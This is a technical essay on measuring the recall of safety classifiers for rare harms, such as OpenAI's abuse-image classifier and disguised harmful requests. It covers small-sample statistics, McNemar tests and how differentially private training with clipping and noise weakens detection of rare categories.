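### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI seems to have built something similar for images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026 it released a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any hash database, and offered it free to approved organisations. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published the classifier's model card, a document on how a model was built and tested, with a section on additional internal signals for severe subcategories. Separate signals would let OpenAI set a different threshold for the worst material and measure recall on it directly. Since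 OpenAI calls them internal, the organisations that use the classifier may not receive them.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and evaluated the model on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. There is no indication that OpenAI also used differential privacy, so the classifier's results are best read as an example of how an ordinary model performs on a severe harm, before any performance loss from private training.

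OpenAI evaluated the classifier both offline and online. Offline evaluation normally uses a fixed set of labelled images, so the developer can count the harmful ones the classifier misses. Online evaluation uses real traffic and shows how many of the flagged images are abusive, but the developer can't identify missed images unless somebody opens the uploads that weren't flagged.

The same classifier can have very different precision in the two settings. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and was a partner in the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI discusses this in the card. The difference in base rate alone can cause it. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is about 99% on a test set that is half harmful, 45% if one image in 100 is harmful, and 0.8% if one in 10,000 is.

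OpenAI's main result comes from images that users uploaded. The company estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first finding. If the classifier finds the same number of real cases with 52% as many flags, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. In the example of a million conversations, the same reduction would cut the number of flags from 10,079 to about 5,240 and the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.5%.

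This looks like a real improvement in ranking, because a stricter threshold on the old tool would normally have lost some abusive images along with the false alarms. Far fewer innocent users also have a stranger look at their pictures. However, the comparison doesn't measure recall. If both tools found 80 abusive images, the result would be the same whether there were 100 to find or 400.

The early partners' figures, which Newsroom America also gives, measure different things. At fal, a platform for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision at a strict threshold, and it does not measure how much abuse material scored below that threshold. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall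 on a single subcategory. The video service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends partly on the company's rules for bans.

The most worrying result that Rodriguez and colleagues report in the card is that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this gap. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of a test set and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

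OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, since no other developer of such a classifier had issued a model card. They are also useful to anyone running the tool. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* points out that a team can send more material to human reviewers where it knows its classifier underperforms, and may set its thresholds wrongly without that knowledge.

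### Fifty test cases

The reliability of a measured gap between two groups depends on the number of harmful cases in each, and for rare harms that number is often small. Suppose a test set contains 50 harmful conversations and the classifier catches 40. Its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

A perfect score on 50 harmful cases still leaves considerable doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate were 6%, the chance of no misses would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. A perfect score is therefore fairly strong evidence against a miss rate above 6%, but not against one of 3% or 4%. In general, no misses in n cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3/n. Estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 harmful cases.

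Random sampling is a very slow way to collect harmful conversations. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, someone would have to read about half a million conversations to find 50 harmful ones, which would also seriously intrude on everyone else's privacy. Searching for harmful conversations that the detector missed is even slower. In the running example, the 20 missed conversations are among 989,921 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about an 82% chance of finding none.

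Developers can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, and give each one less weight in the final estimate to make up for the oversampling. This finds near misses with relatively little reading, but does little for harmful conversations with very low scores, which may be the ones that private training affects most. A second source of cases, such as user reports, can help. If users report 25 harmful conversations and the classifier had already flagged 20 of them, its recall is probably around 80%, provided that users do not mostly report the obvious cases.

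Duplicates can distort the comparison between private and ordinary training. If near-copies of training examples get into the test set, an ordinary model can detect them from memory more easily than a private one. This would inflate the ordinary model's recall and overstate how much private training reduces detection. OpenAI's card has a section on deduplication. For conversations, a sensible precaution is to put all of a user's messages in the same set, either training or test.

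### Two models, the same cases

Suppose the ordinary model catches 40 of the 50 cases and the private model catches 32. Because both models scored the same conversations, it is better to compare them on the cases where they disagree than to check whether their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals here, 67% to 89% and 50% to 76%, do overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference between the models.

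McNemar's test compares two models on the same cases. It ignores the cases that both models catch or both miss, and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each remaining case were equally likely to favor either model. Suppose the ordinary model has 80% recall and the private model has 64%. If the private model misses nine cases that the ordinary one catches, and catches one that the ordinary one misses, the probability is about 0.02, which is decent evidence of a loss in detection. If the disagreements split 14 to six instead, the recall figures are the same but the probability is 0.12.

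The test has little power to detect small losses. With five disagreements or fewer, the exact version can't produce a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05, even if the private model is wrong in all of them. On 50 test cases, a private model could lose ten points of recall without the result being statistically significant.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* illustrates how little a test can show when a category has few prompts. OpenAI tried to make its image generators produce forbidden pictures and recorded how often an unsafe one got past the full set of safeguards. For extremism, the rate was 2.56% with the previous generator and zero with both new ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If that was the test size, the 2.56% represents a single picture, and the zeros are compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%.

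OpenAI used the exact McNemar test and found some minor regressions but no statistically significant change in the share of unsafe pictures in any category. It warned that the differing sample sizes affect precision. The finding is correct but not very reassuring, because with so few unsafe pictures the test might well have missed a real regression.

### Subcategories and repeated runs

The running example becomes more alarming when the harmful conversations are split by kind. Suppose 70 of the 100 are plainly worded and 30 are disguised:

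| | Ordinary model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded, caught out of 70 | 66 (94%) | 61 (87%) |
| Disguised, caught out of 30 | 14 (47%) | 3 (10%) |
| All harmful, caught out of 100 | 80 (80%) | 64 (64%) |

The private model has lost almost all its ability to catch disguised requests, which is hard to tell from the overall fall of 16 points. Block rates for OpenAI's image generators also vary a lot by category. Among prompts that ended in either a block or an unsafe picture, the safeguards for one of the new generators blocked about 95% overall, but the rate was 99% for sexual content and only about 78% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

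A small test set gives imprecise detection rates for its subcategories. If a set of 50 has the same mix, only 15 cases are disguised, and catching seven of them gives an interval for the detection rate from about 25% to 70%. It makes sense to choose a few subcategories in advance, based on how severe or varied their cases are, and collect extra test cases for those. Testing many subcategories and reporting the worst risks mistaking chance for a real difference. If private training made no difference to any of ten subcategories, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would still have about a 40% chance of showing at least one apparent difference.

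All these intervals describe one trained model. Retraining the classifier gives a somewhat different model, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random, and DP-SGD adds random noise at every step. If recall on the rare category varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points, the difference between one private run and one ordinary run has a standard deviation of about seven, so a loss of eight points could be due to chance. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about three points.

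A convincing comparison needs both a larger test set and more runs, because a larger test set does not reduce this variation and more runs do not make up for having only 50 test cases. Repeated private runs also use more of the privacy budget. If the developer trains five models on the same people's data and releases the best, the budget has to cover the choice among all five.

### When the test set is private too

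Recall measured on real conversations can reveal something about the people who wrote them. Suppose a developer publishes that a classifier caught exactly 40 of 50 suicidal messages, and someone already knows the results for 49 of them. That person can work out whether the classifier caught the last one.

To prevent this, the developer can add random noise to the count before using or publishing it. If each person contributes one conversation, no one person can change the number caught by more than one. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (similar to a bell curve but with a sharper peak) with a standard deviation of √2/ε then satisfies differential privacy at ε with δ = 0. At ε = 1, the noise is typically about 1.4 cases, or 2.8 points of recall on a test set of 50, which is small compared with the sampling error. At ε = 0.1, it is about 14 cases, or 28 points, which makes the result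 useless.

Every number that the developer takes from the test set uses part of the budget. If the developer compares ten models at a total of ε = 1 and divides the budget equally, each model gets ε = 0.1. Testing on people who contributed nothing to training helps, because their conversations use only the testing budget.

If each person's conversation belongs to only one subcategory, the developer can count the catches in every subcategory at the full ε = 1, without dividing the privacy budget among them. But the noise is as large in a small subcategory as in a big one. With five test cases, noise of 1.4 cases amounts to 28 percentage points of recall.

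## How clipping and noise weaken a rare category

DP-SGD adds two steps to ordinary training, clipping and noise. Experiments have shown that either step alone does modest harm to a rare category, but the two together can do a lot of harm.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of eights in the training data of a standard set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. The other digits had about 6,000 images each. They chose 8 because an ordinary model already misclassifies it more often than any other digit, and can mistake it for a 3 or a 9. For comparison, they tracked the digit 2, which the model rarely confuses with an 8.

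With ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered the figure for eights to 93%. Using both lowered it to 77%, whereas adding the two separate losses would give 89%. The figure for twos fell only to 98%. Only the model trained with both was private (ε = 6.23), because differential privacy requires both steps.

### One batch of 256 images

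Much of the gap arises because each training step uses few eights. A batch of 256 images from a training set of 54,649 contains 2.3 eights on average, compared with about 28 of each other digit. Roughly one batch in ten contains no eights.

After clipping, no gradient is longer than 1. Even if the gradients of all the eights in a batch pointed in the same direction, their sum would have a length of only 2.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, so the signal from the eights is at most 2.9 times the noise, compared with 35 times for a common digit.

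The researchers also tried leaving only 50 eights in the training data. About four in five batches then contain no eights, and their average signal is at most 0.24, less than a third of the noise. Ordinary training also did worse with so few examples, but private training could not learn the digit at all when ε was below 10.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) expresses this ratio as the effective noise multiplier, which is the noise divided by the probability that an example enters the batch. Here it is 0.8 ÷ (256/54,649), or about 171. In a single step, the noise is as large as the average combined gradient of 171 training examples whose gradients all point in the same direction. A class of 50 is too small to exceed that noise, though a class of 500 can.

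Dataset size matters only through the sampling probability. Suppose a developer has a million messages, 500 of which are disguised weapons requests, and trains with the same noise and batches of 4,096. Each batch then contains about two disguised requests, so the ratio is nearly the same as for the eights. Adding another million harmless messages and doubling the batch size would not improve the ratio.

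### Why the two steps do more damage together

In ordinary training, long gradients make up for a rare class having few examples. A model that keeps getting a class wrong produces long gradients for it, and these change the model more than the short gradients of classes it has already learned. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model without clipping or noise, the average gradient for eights, the rare class, started at a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. After ten passes through the data, the average gradient for every digit was below 1, because the model had learned to recognize eights too.

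In training with both clipping and noise, the average gradient length for eights, measured before clipping, reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. For common digits it fell from 23 to 11. If each image's gradient had the average length for its digit, and images of the same digit pulled in the same direction, the combined gradient of the eights in a batch at the end of training would have a length of about 260 before clipping, not far below the 310 for a common digit. Clipping would reduce these lengths to 2.3 for the eights and 28 for the common digit.

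Clipping also changes the step's direction. If the two pulls are at right angles, the step points about 40 degrees away from the common digit's direction without clipping, and only about 5 degrees away with it. A higher learning rate can lengthen the clipped step without turning it back towards the eights.

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested clipping's effects on the length and direction of each training step separately, with eights made rare and no noise added. The model recognised 93.5% of eights when clipping changed only the length, and 84.1% when it changed only the direction. For twos, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. So most of the harm from clipping seems to come from the change in direction.

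*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem to show that a very low clipping limit can move an estimate to the majority's value, even without noise. The task is to estimate the average of a set of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1. Each number pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate. At the correct answer, 0.4, the pulls balance, because 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6. If no pull can exceed 0.01, the zeros pull with 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 and the ones with 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, so the estimate falls to about 0.

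The eights did better than that under clipping alone, and the length of their gradient eventually fell from 116 to below 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that clipped gradients could still update parts of the network that the other digits hardly affect. They conjecture that under noise alone, the eights' gradients were long enough (over 20) to outweigh the noise. Combining clipping and noise prevents both effects. The model doesn't learn the eights, so their gradients stay long, and clipping keeps removing more than 99% of each one.

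*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the same feedback in a more realistic task, sorting photographs into 397 kinds of scene. The paper measures how much of a class's gradients remains after clipping by the class's *retained weight*, which is the average of the clipping factor min(1, C/‖g‖) over its examples. At the average gradient lengths in the digit experiment, this factor is about 9% for a common digit and 0.9% for the eights.

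In the scene task, gradients grew larger as the privacy guarantee became stricter, and a low clipping limit reduced the weight of the hardest classes most. Raising the limit adds noise, but it still helped those classes and only slightly hurt the easy ones. Developers who follow the usual advice to lower the limit when privacy is strict may therefore be making their models worse on rare categories.

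### How signal and noise add up

A signal that is weak in one step can still exceed the noise over thousands of training steps. Sixty passes through the digits in batches of 256 take about 12,800 steps. Pulls in a constant direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. Each of the 500 eights is used about 60 times, so their pulls could add up to 30,000. The noise along the same direction adds up to about 0.8 × √12,800, or 90.

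This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the gradients from all eights point in the same direction. It implies that even 50 eights, with a total gradient length of 3,000, should be easy to learn. In a network with 431,000 parameters, the gradients from two images of the same digit may overlap only slightly. If 1% of each gradient's length lies in a shared direction, 500 eights give a signal of 300 against noise of 90, and 50 eights give a signal of 30 against the same noise. This fits the observed results, but the 1% is only an illustration.

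The sum also leaves out changes in the useful direction as the model learns, which may make early gradients useless later. Some of the eights' gradient also has to offset gradients from threes and nines that push the same parameters the opposite way. And noise affects every parameter, including those that detect loops and strokes. At each step, the noise vector has a length of about 525, more than twice the maximum combined length of all 256 clipped gradients. When noise damages something the model uses to recognize twos, the 28 twos in the next batch help repair it, but only two or three eights are available to repair similar damage for their category.

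### Batch size, training length and noise

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied the settings one at a time. Larger batches narrowed the gap between 8 and 2, as expected, because doubling the batch size to 512 doubles the number of eights in each batch without adding noise. But larger batches also use each example in a larger share of the steps, which raises ε.

If the developer adds noise to bring ε back down, most of the benefit of larger batches can disappear. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) adjusted the noise to reach ε = 3 after 60 passes at every batch size, scaled the learning rate to match, and found almost identical training curves. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved in *Subsampling is not Magic* that as the number of steps grows without limit, the effective privacy noise stops depending on batch size. Larger batches still help by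 reducing the randomness that comes from which examples are drawn into each batch. That randomness matters more for a class with two examples in a batch than for one with 28.

Batches can also be too large. With a fixed number of passes over the data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, and Rehn and colleagues found that accuracy on one image dataset fell when training took fewer than about 20 steps. Under strict privacy, moderate batches sometimes work better than large ones.

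Longer training did not close the gap in the digit experiment and kept using up the privacy budget. There is a simple reason to expect this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, use a standard formula in which the noise in the average gradient must be about

C × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / (N × ε)

for T steps on N examples. Noise per step therefore has to grow with √T. Over T steps it accumulates by another factor of √T, so the total noise grows in proportion to T, exactly as fast as the signal. For a class of k examples whose clipped gradients have a fraction a of their length in common, the final ratio of signal to noise is roughly

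a × k × ε / √ln(1/δ)

The number of steps, the clipping limit and the size of the dataset cancel out. Halving the number of rare examples weakens the category as much as halving ε. This rough guide applies only to DP-SGD, leaves out constants, and has the same weaknesses as the simple sum. Other private methods can do better, but there is a limit to how much.

Changing the noise did not close the accuracy gap between eights and twos either. With the other settings fixed, 0.7 was the lowest noise multiplier that kept ε below 10. The researchers also adjusted the clipping limit to suit each noise level and reported the best result. The gap was still at least 20 percentage points in every private model, compared with less than three in the ordinary one.

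### How far the digit result carries over

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with different networks, and the results vary widely. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, made 5 the rare digit instead of 8 and used 3,000 images of each of the other digits.

| Experiment | Rare digit in training | ε | Recognised without privacy | Recognised with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
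| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 500 eights | 6.23 | 97% | 77% |
| Esipova and colleagues | Eights, about 1% of images | 5.90 | 84% | 26% |
| Xu and Chen | 500 fives | 3 | Not reported | 93% |

Esipova and colleagues used the same clipping limit, noise level and number of passes as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, but a different network, which was already much worse at recognising eights without privacy. Xu and Chen got the best result under the strictest guarantee, with a clipping limit of 0.1 and a choice of several learning rates. Fives may also be easier than eights. Google PAIR notes that some digits need more training data or weaker privacy than others, and gives 8 as an example. The 20-point loss is therefore one result among several, and we can't use it to predict how much recall a safety classifier would lose.

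Poorly chosen settings could explain some of the damage, since a clipping limit or learning rate that suits ordinary training may not suit DP-SGD. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this by removing about 90% of the eights and training with many combinations of settings at ε = 5. Private training widened the accuracy gap between eights and twos under every combination except those that also did badly with ordinary training. Tuning the settings for private training raised overall accuracy but did not reliably narrow the gap.

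A shifted threshold could also explain part of the gap, since a private model might still rank eights correctly but seldom predict such a rare class. Demelius and colleagues found that the gap in AUC between the two digits also widened, which is some evidence that the threshold is not the whole explanation.

Private training can harm small groups more, but it doesn't do so in every dataset or by every measure. In predicting who would pass a US bar exam, it lowered overall accuracy without widening the accuracy gap between men and women. In predicting employment, it widened the gap between people with and without vision difficulties in AUC but not in accuracy.

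### Faces, tweets and species

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a pattern similar to the digit results in larger experiments. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the second group. But most of the darker-skinned faces had to come from a second image collection, so the groups may have differed in more than skin colour. In a separate test on age, they divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The groups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training lost the most accuracy under private training.

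The tweet task was to tell positive posts from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. After two days of training, the private model could not match the ordinary one, so the researchers made the task easier. They added an emoji to 90% of the tweets, and the emoji revealed both the answer and the dialect. At ε = 3.87 and 8.99, the private models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly but still did much worse than the ordinary model on the African-American English tweets. Even for such a simple clue, 1,000 examples were not enough for the private models to learn it reliably, but this is little evidence about how well they would recognise subtle language.

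The species test used 60,000 photographs in eight classes, from 20,574 of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but was much worse on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, with good accuracy despite few images. A full private run took about four days, so the researchers could do only one, and better settings might have reduced the loss of accuracy. They also found that private training favoured common words in a federated language model.

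### Patterns that a model must memorise

The experiments show that private training can damage rare classes, but they don't show which cases within a class are affected most. Zhang and colleagues address this with a mathematical model in which every example combines a signal shared by the whole class with a pattern that varies between examples. Patterns in the same class still have some structure in common. A network can recognise a new case by the shared signal or, if that signal is weak, by relying on patterns it memorised from training examples.

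A plainly worded suicidal message probably shares a strong signal with other such messages, but the network may detect a weapons request disguised as a riddle only if it has memorised something from a similar riddle.

The theory shows how DP-SGD suppresses memorisation. How strongly the network memorises a pattern grows with each step, in proportion to a clipping factor:

Λ = C / (size of the signal + size of the pattern)

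Clipping makes this factor smaller, and noise then disrupts what the network has memorised. In ordinary training, the error on the training data can approach zero, but the theory's limit for private training includes a term that remains however long training lasts.

Noise affects long-tailed cases more than typical ones. Typical cases share a signal that lies in one direction, so only the noise along that direction matters much. Long-tailed cases rely on memorised patterns, which are spread over many directions and pick up noise from all of them. In the formula for long-tailed cases, the noise is multiplied by √(d + L²), where d is the number of dimensions and L measures how atypical the cases are. With 1,000 dimensions, this factor is at least about 32.

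In ordinary training, more atypical examples can reduce the error because the network can memorise their distinctive patterns. By this argument, the benefit disappears once the privacy noise is strong enough, so a developer who adds a dozen very strange abuse cases to a private training set may gain nothing from them.

The theory compares upper limits on error, and a higher limit for long-tailed cases doesn't prove that their actual error is higher. It also rests on strong assumptions:

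- The network has only two layers, with more capacity than it needs to fit the training data.
- Each class has one signal, at right angles to every other class's signal.
- Every batch contains a fixed share of the whole dataset.
- The model is never perfectly confident on a test example.

The experiments therefore matter as much as the proofs. Private training at ε = 8, on artificial data that matched the assumptions, left much of the shared signal intact but sharply reduced memorisation. The private network was nearly perfect when the signal was strong but did badly when it was weak, even where an ordinary network could succeed by memorising.

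Zhang and colleagues then tested real images of digits and everyday objects. They ranked the test images by how much each added to the variety within its class, and treated the highest-ranked as long-tailed. Networks trained ordinarily were about equally accurate on all the images, while those trained privately were clearly less accurate on the long-tailed ones. This supports the prediction beyond the artificial data, with networks of more than two layers and a batch size of 256, which was less than half a percent of the digits. But variety within a class is only a stand-in for needing memorisation, and some of the long-tailed images may just be hard to read.

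### Feature size, clipping and imbalance

Xu and Chen's theory also covers a two-layer network, but asks why some groups lose more than others. Each class in their model has a common feature and a rare one. Three quantities determine how much privacy noise harms the cases with a given feature:

- F, the feature-to-noise ratio, is the size of the feature divided by the size of the privacy noise.
- Λ, the clipping factor, is the clipping limit C divided by the size of the feature plus the size of the irrelevant background.
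- γ is the share of the training data that has the feature.

The part of the error limit that comes from privacy is proportional to 1/(Λ × γ × F). If a group has a tenth of the data and loses twice as much to clipping, this part of its limit is 20 times as high, even if its feature is just as large.

A larger feature also produces longer gradients and so more clipping, which offsets some of its benefit. In Xu and Chen's artificial data, the best-placed group had a feature of size 4 and made up 44% of the data, while the worst-placed group had a feature of size 0.5 and made up 11%. The background had a size of about 2. These figures make the privacy part of the limit about 13 times higher for the worst-placed group, which had a quarter as much data. When Xu and Chen trained the network, the groups with smaller features had higher error, and the gaps grew as they added noise.

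They varied the number of fives in the training data to test the effect of imbalance. At ε = 3, the private model recognised 71% of fives after training on 100 of them, 93% after 500, 96% after 1,000 and 97% after 3,000. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred examples, which is encouraging for developers who can find that many. But without a model trained without privacy protection for comparison, it is unclear how much of the shortfall at 100 examples was due to privacy.

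To test feature size, researchers added a border around each image and shrank the result to the original size, so that the digit took up less of the picture. Accuracy fell from 97% with no border to 95% at a padding ratio of 50% and 86% at 75%. For photographs of objects, it fell from 58% to 46%. The theory predicts this, but it would be expected anyway because small digits are harder for any model to read. The private model also tended to misread badly written digits, as expected if those digits have weaker features.

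Xu and Chen go beyond an upper limit on the expected error and prove a minimum, which also rises as a feature gets rarer or weaker. This minimum is informative only for large datasets, because its formula subtracts a term that is large when there are few examples. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume large batches and a model that is never perfect. They also assume that every feature is larger than the privacy noise, which may be reasonable for an explicit threat of suicide but may not hold for a faint warning sign. If it doesn't hold, their results do not apply.

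## Limits on any private learner with few examples

DP-SGD lowered accuracy on the eights by 20 points, but a better algorithm might have lowered it less. Other losses follow from the definition of differential privacy, so no private algorithm can avoid them. These losses are severe when only three people's data show a new kind of harm, but they usually fade long before there are hundreds of similar examples.

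### What a few examples can teach

Suppose k people each contribute one example of a harm that is otherwise missing from the training data. Let p₀ be the chance that a model trained without those examples flags a new message of that kind, and pₖ the chance after training with all k. If we add the examples one at a time, each dataset is adjacent to the next, so the definition applies at every step:

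p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

After k steps this becomes

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

The brackets hold k terms, and the last is the largest, so the part with δ is at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. This property, called group privacy, gives the k people together a budget of kε and a δ that grows very quickly with k.

At ε = 1, three examples can multiply the chance of detection by at most e³, or about 20. If a model trained without them would flag 1% of such messages, a model trained with them can flag at most about 20%. If δ is one in a million, the δ term adds only about 0.001 percentage points to this limit.

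That second part matters more as k grows. For 12 examples it is 0.72, and for 13 it is already above 2. Beyond about 12 examples, then, the formula allows any level of detection, even if the model had no chance at all without them. (The exact sum in the brackets gives a limit for two more examples.)

If the starting chance is 1%, it takes fewer examples to weaken the limit. The privacy definition applies to misses as well as detections, and using both inequalities at each step caps the chance of detection at 55% with four examples, 83% with five and 94% with six.

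The number of examples needed also depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, multiplying the chance of detection by 20 takes at least 30 examples. At ε = 8, the definition of differential privacy hardly limits what a model can learn from a single example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on 500 images of the digit 8 at ε = 6.23, so group privacy can't explain why their private model did so badly.

A ceiling is not a promise that some algorithm can reach it. Gaussian noise, the kind that DP-SGD adds, permits less than the definition does. Consider a procedure that releases one total with just enough noise for ε = 1 and δ of one in a million. Each example can shift the total by at most 0.24 standard deviations of the noise. Starting from a 1% chance of detection, the two ceilings are:

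| Examples of the new harm | Most the definition allows | Most this Gaussian noise allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The right-hand column assumes that all the examples push the total in the same direction and that nothing else interferes, conditions that real training rarely comes close to meeting. Even so, the limit almost disappears with twenty examples. Group privacy therefore prevents learning from a handful of examples but does not explain failures to learn from hundreds.

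If the privacy unit is the user, three messages from one person count as only one example here.

### A classifier with a single threshold

Group privacy gives an upper limit on performance but doesn't estimate how well a particular private classifier would do. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) works out that estimate for one of the simplest classifiers. Each case has one measurement. The measurements follow a bell curve around one average for harmless cases and around a higher average for harmful cases, both with standard deviation σ. The classifier flags every case above the midpoint between the two averages.

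To find the midpoint privately, the developer limits every measurement to the range from −R to R, averages each class, adds Gaussian noise to both averages and takes the point halfway between them. With n₀ harmless examples, n₁ harmful ones and r = n₀/n₁, the researchers' Proposition 10 bounds the error in the midpoint by a constant times the square root of

σ²/n₀ × (1 + r) + 2R² ln(1.25/δ)/(n₀²ε²) × (1 + r²)

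The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe the privacy error as growing in proportion to the imbalance r, which could give the impression that a developer should throw away harmless examples. But r/n₀ is just 1/n₁. Substituting that gives

σ² × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) + 2R² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² × (1/n₀² + 1/n₁²)

When harmless examples are plentiful, the error depends almost entirely on n₁, the number of harmful examples. A developer with 500 harmful examples gets nearly the same privacy error with 500,000 harmless examples as with five million, even though r, the ratio of harmless to harmful examples, is ten times as large with five million. Halving the number of harmful examples doubles the privacy error but raises the sampling error by only about 41%.

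The privacy term is the larger of the two when

n₁ < 2 × (R/σ)² × ln(1.25/δ)/ε²

Suppose the averages lie at −σ and σ, and there are a million examples. The proposition then requires R to be about 7σ. Splitting a total ε of 1 equally between the two noisy averages gives each 0.5. With a total δ of one in a million, the privacy term is larger than the sampling term when there are fewer than about 5,800 harmful examples. The proposition's bound on sampling error is loose, and a direct calculation from the noise puts the crossover nearer 23,000.

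Both errors can be small when there are enough harmful examples. With 500, the privacy noise typically moves the threshold by 0.15σ, so a classifier that should have had 84% recall might end up with 80% or 87%. With 50, the typical shift is 1.5σ. Recall might then fall to 31%, or it might rise to 99% while the classifier flags 69% of harmless cases.

When the learner uses a single measurement, the noise moves only the threshold, which a developer can reset. The noise would also tilt the boundary if the learner used hundreds of measurements, and this would make the ranking worse.

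Some privacy error of this form is unavoidable. If ε is 1 and one of 50 harmful examples changes by σ, their average changes by 0.02σ, and no private learner can reliably respond to the difference. But a typical error of 1.5σ is far larger. Most of it comes from the wide range R and the crude way of adding noise. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that there are better private methods for estimating an average.

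### Feldman's argument for memorisation

In the bell-curve example, all the harmful cases resemble each other. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data in which many cases have almost no companions. The argument has five steps:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed among leaves. A few subpopulations are large, and a long tail of them are so small that a dataset of n examples contains only one member of each.
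2. A learner often cannot label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen a member. After seeing one, it does noticeably better on the others.
3. A lone example doesn't show how rare its subpopulation is. It may make up about one case in n, so that more will turn up, or it may be a freak that nobody will meet again.
4. Subpopulations of about one in n add up to a large share of future cases. To get close to the best possible accuracy, a learner must therefore fit its lone examples, including the freaks and some that have the wrong label.
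5. Fitting a label that the rest of the data could not have predicted is memorisation, and differential privacy limits it.

Feldman measures the memorisation of an example as the chance that the model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training on the same data without it. The main theorem shows how much a learner's error rate rises when it fails to fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation. In one calculation, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the size of each subpopulation is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

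For the last step, Feldman shows that a private learner labels a lone example correctly with a probability of at most

e^ε × (chance of the best guess without it) + δ

With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, Feldman's limit is about 27%. It holds even if the guarantee protects only the labels. Zhang and colleagues derive a loss on long-tailed data for DP-SGD in a two-layer network, but Feldman's limit applies to every private learner.

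The same theory explains why a smaller group can lose more accuracy. With 5,000 subpopulations, ten labels and ε of about 1.8, limited memorisation lowers accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points when there are 50,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, it lowers accuracy by at least 3.5 points, because more of the subpopulations have only one example.

The limit is weaker for a classifier with two labels. If harmful and harmless are equally likely guesses, Feldman's formula gives no limit once ε exceeds 0.69, although a tighter calculation gives a limit of 73% at ε = 1. Overall error is also a poor measure of safety when harm is rare, so the limit on recall is more relevant. The group-privacy formula shows that, at ε = 1, one example can raise detection from 1% to at most 2.7%.

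### Removing the memorised pictures

Feldman's proof concerns an idealised dataset, so whether it applies to real data has to be tested. Feldman and Zhang (2020) did this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, using three image datasets: the handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes), and the much larger ImageNet.

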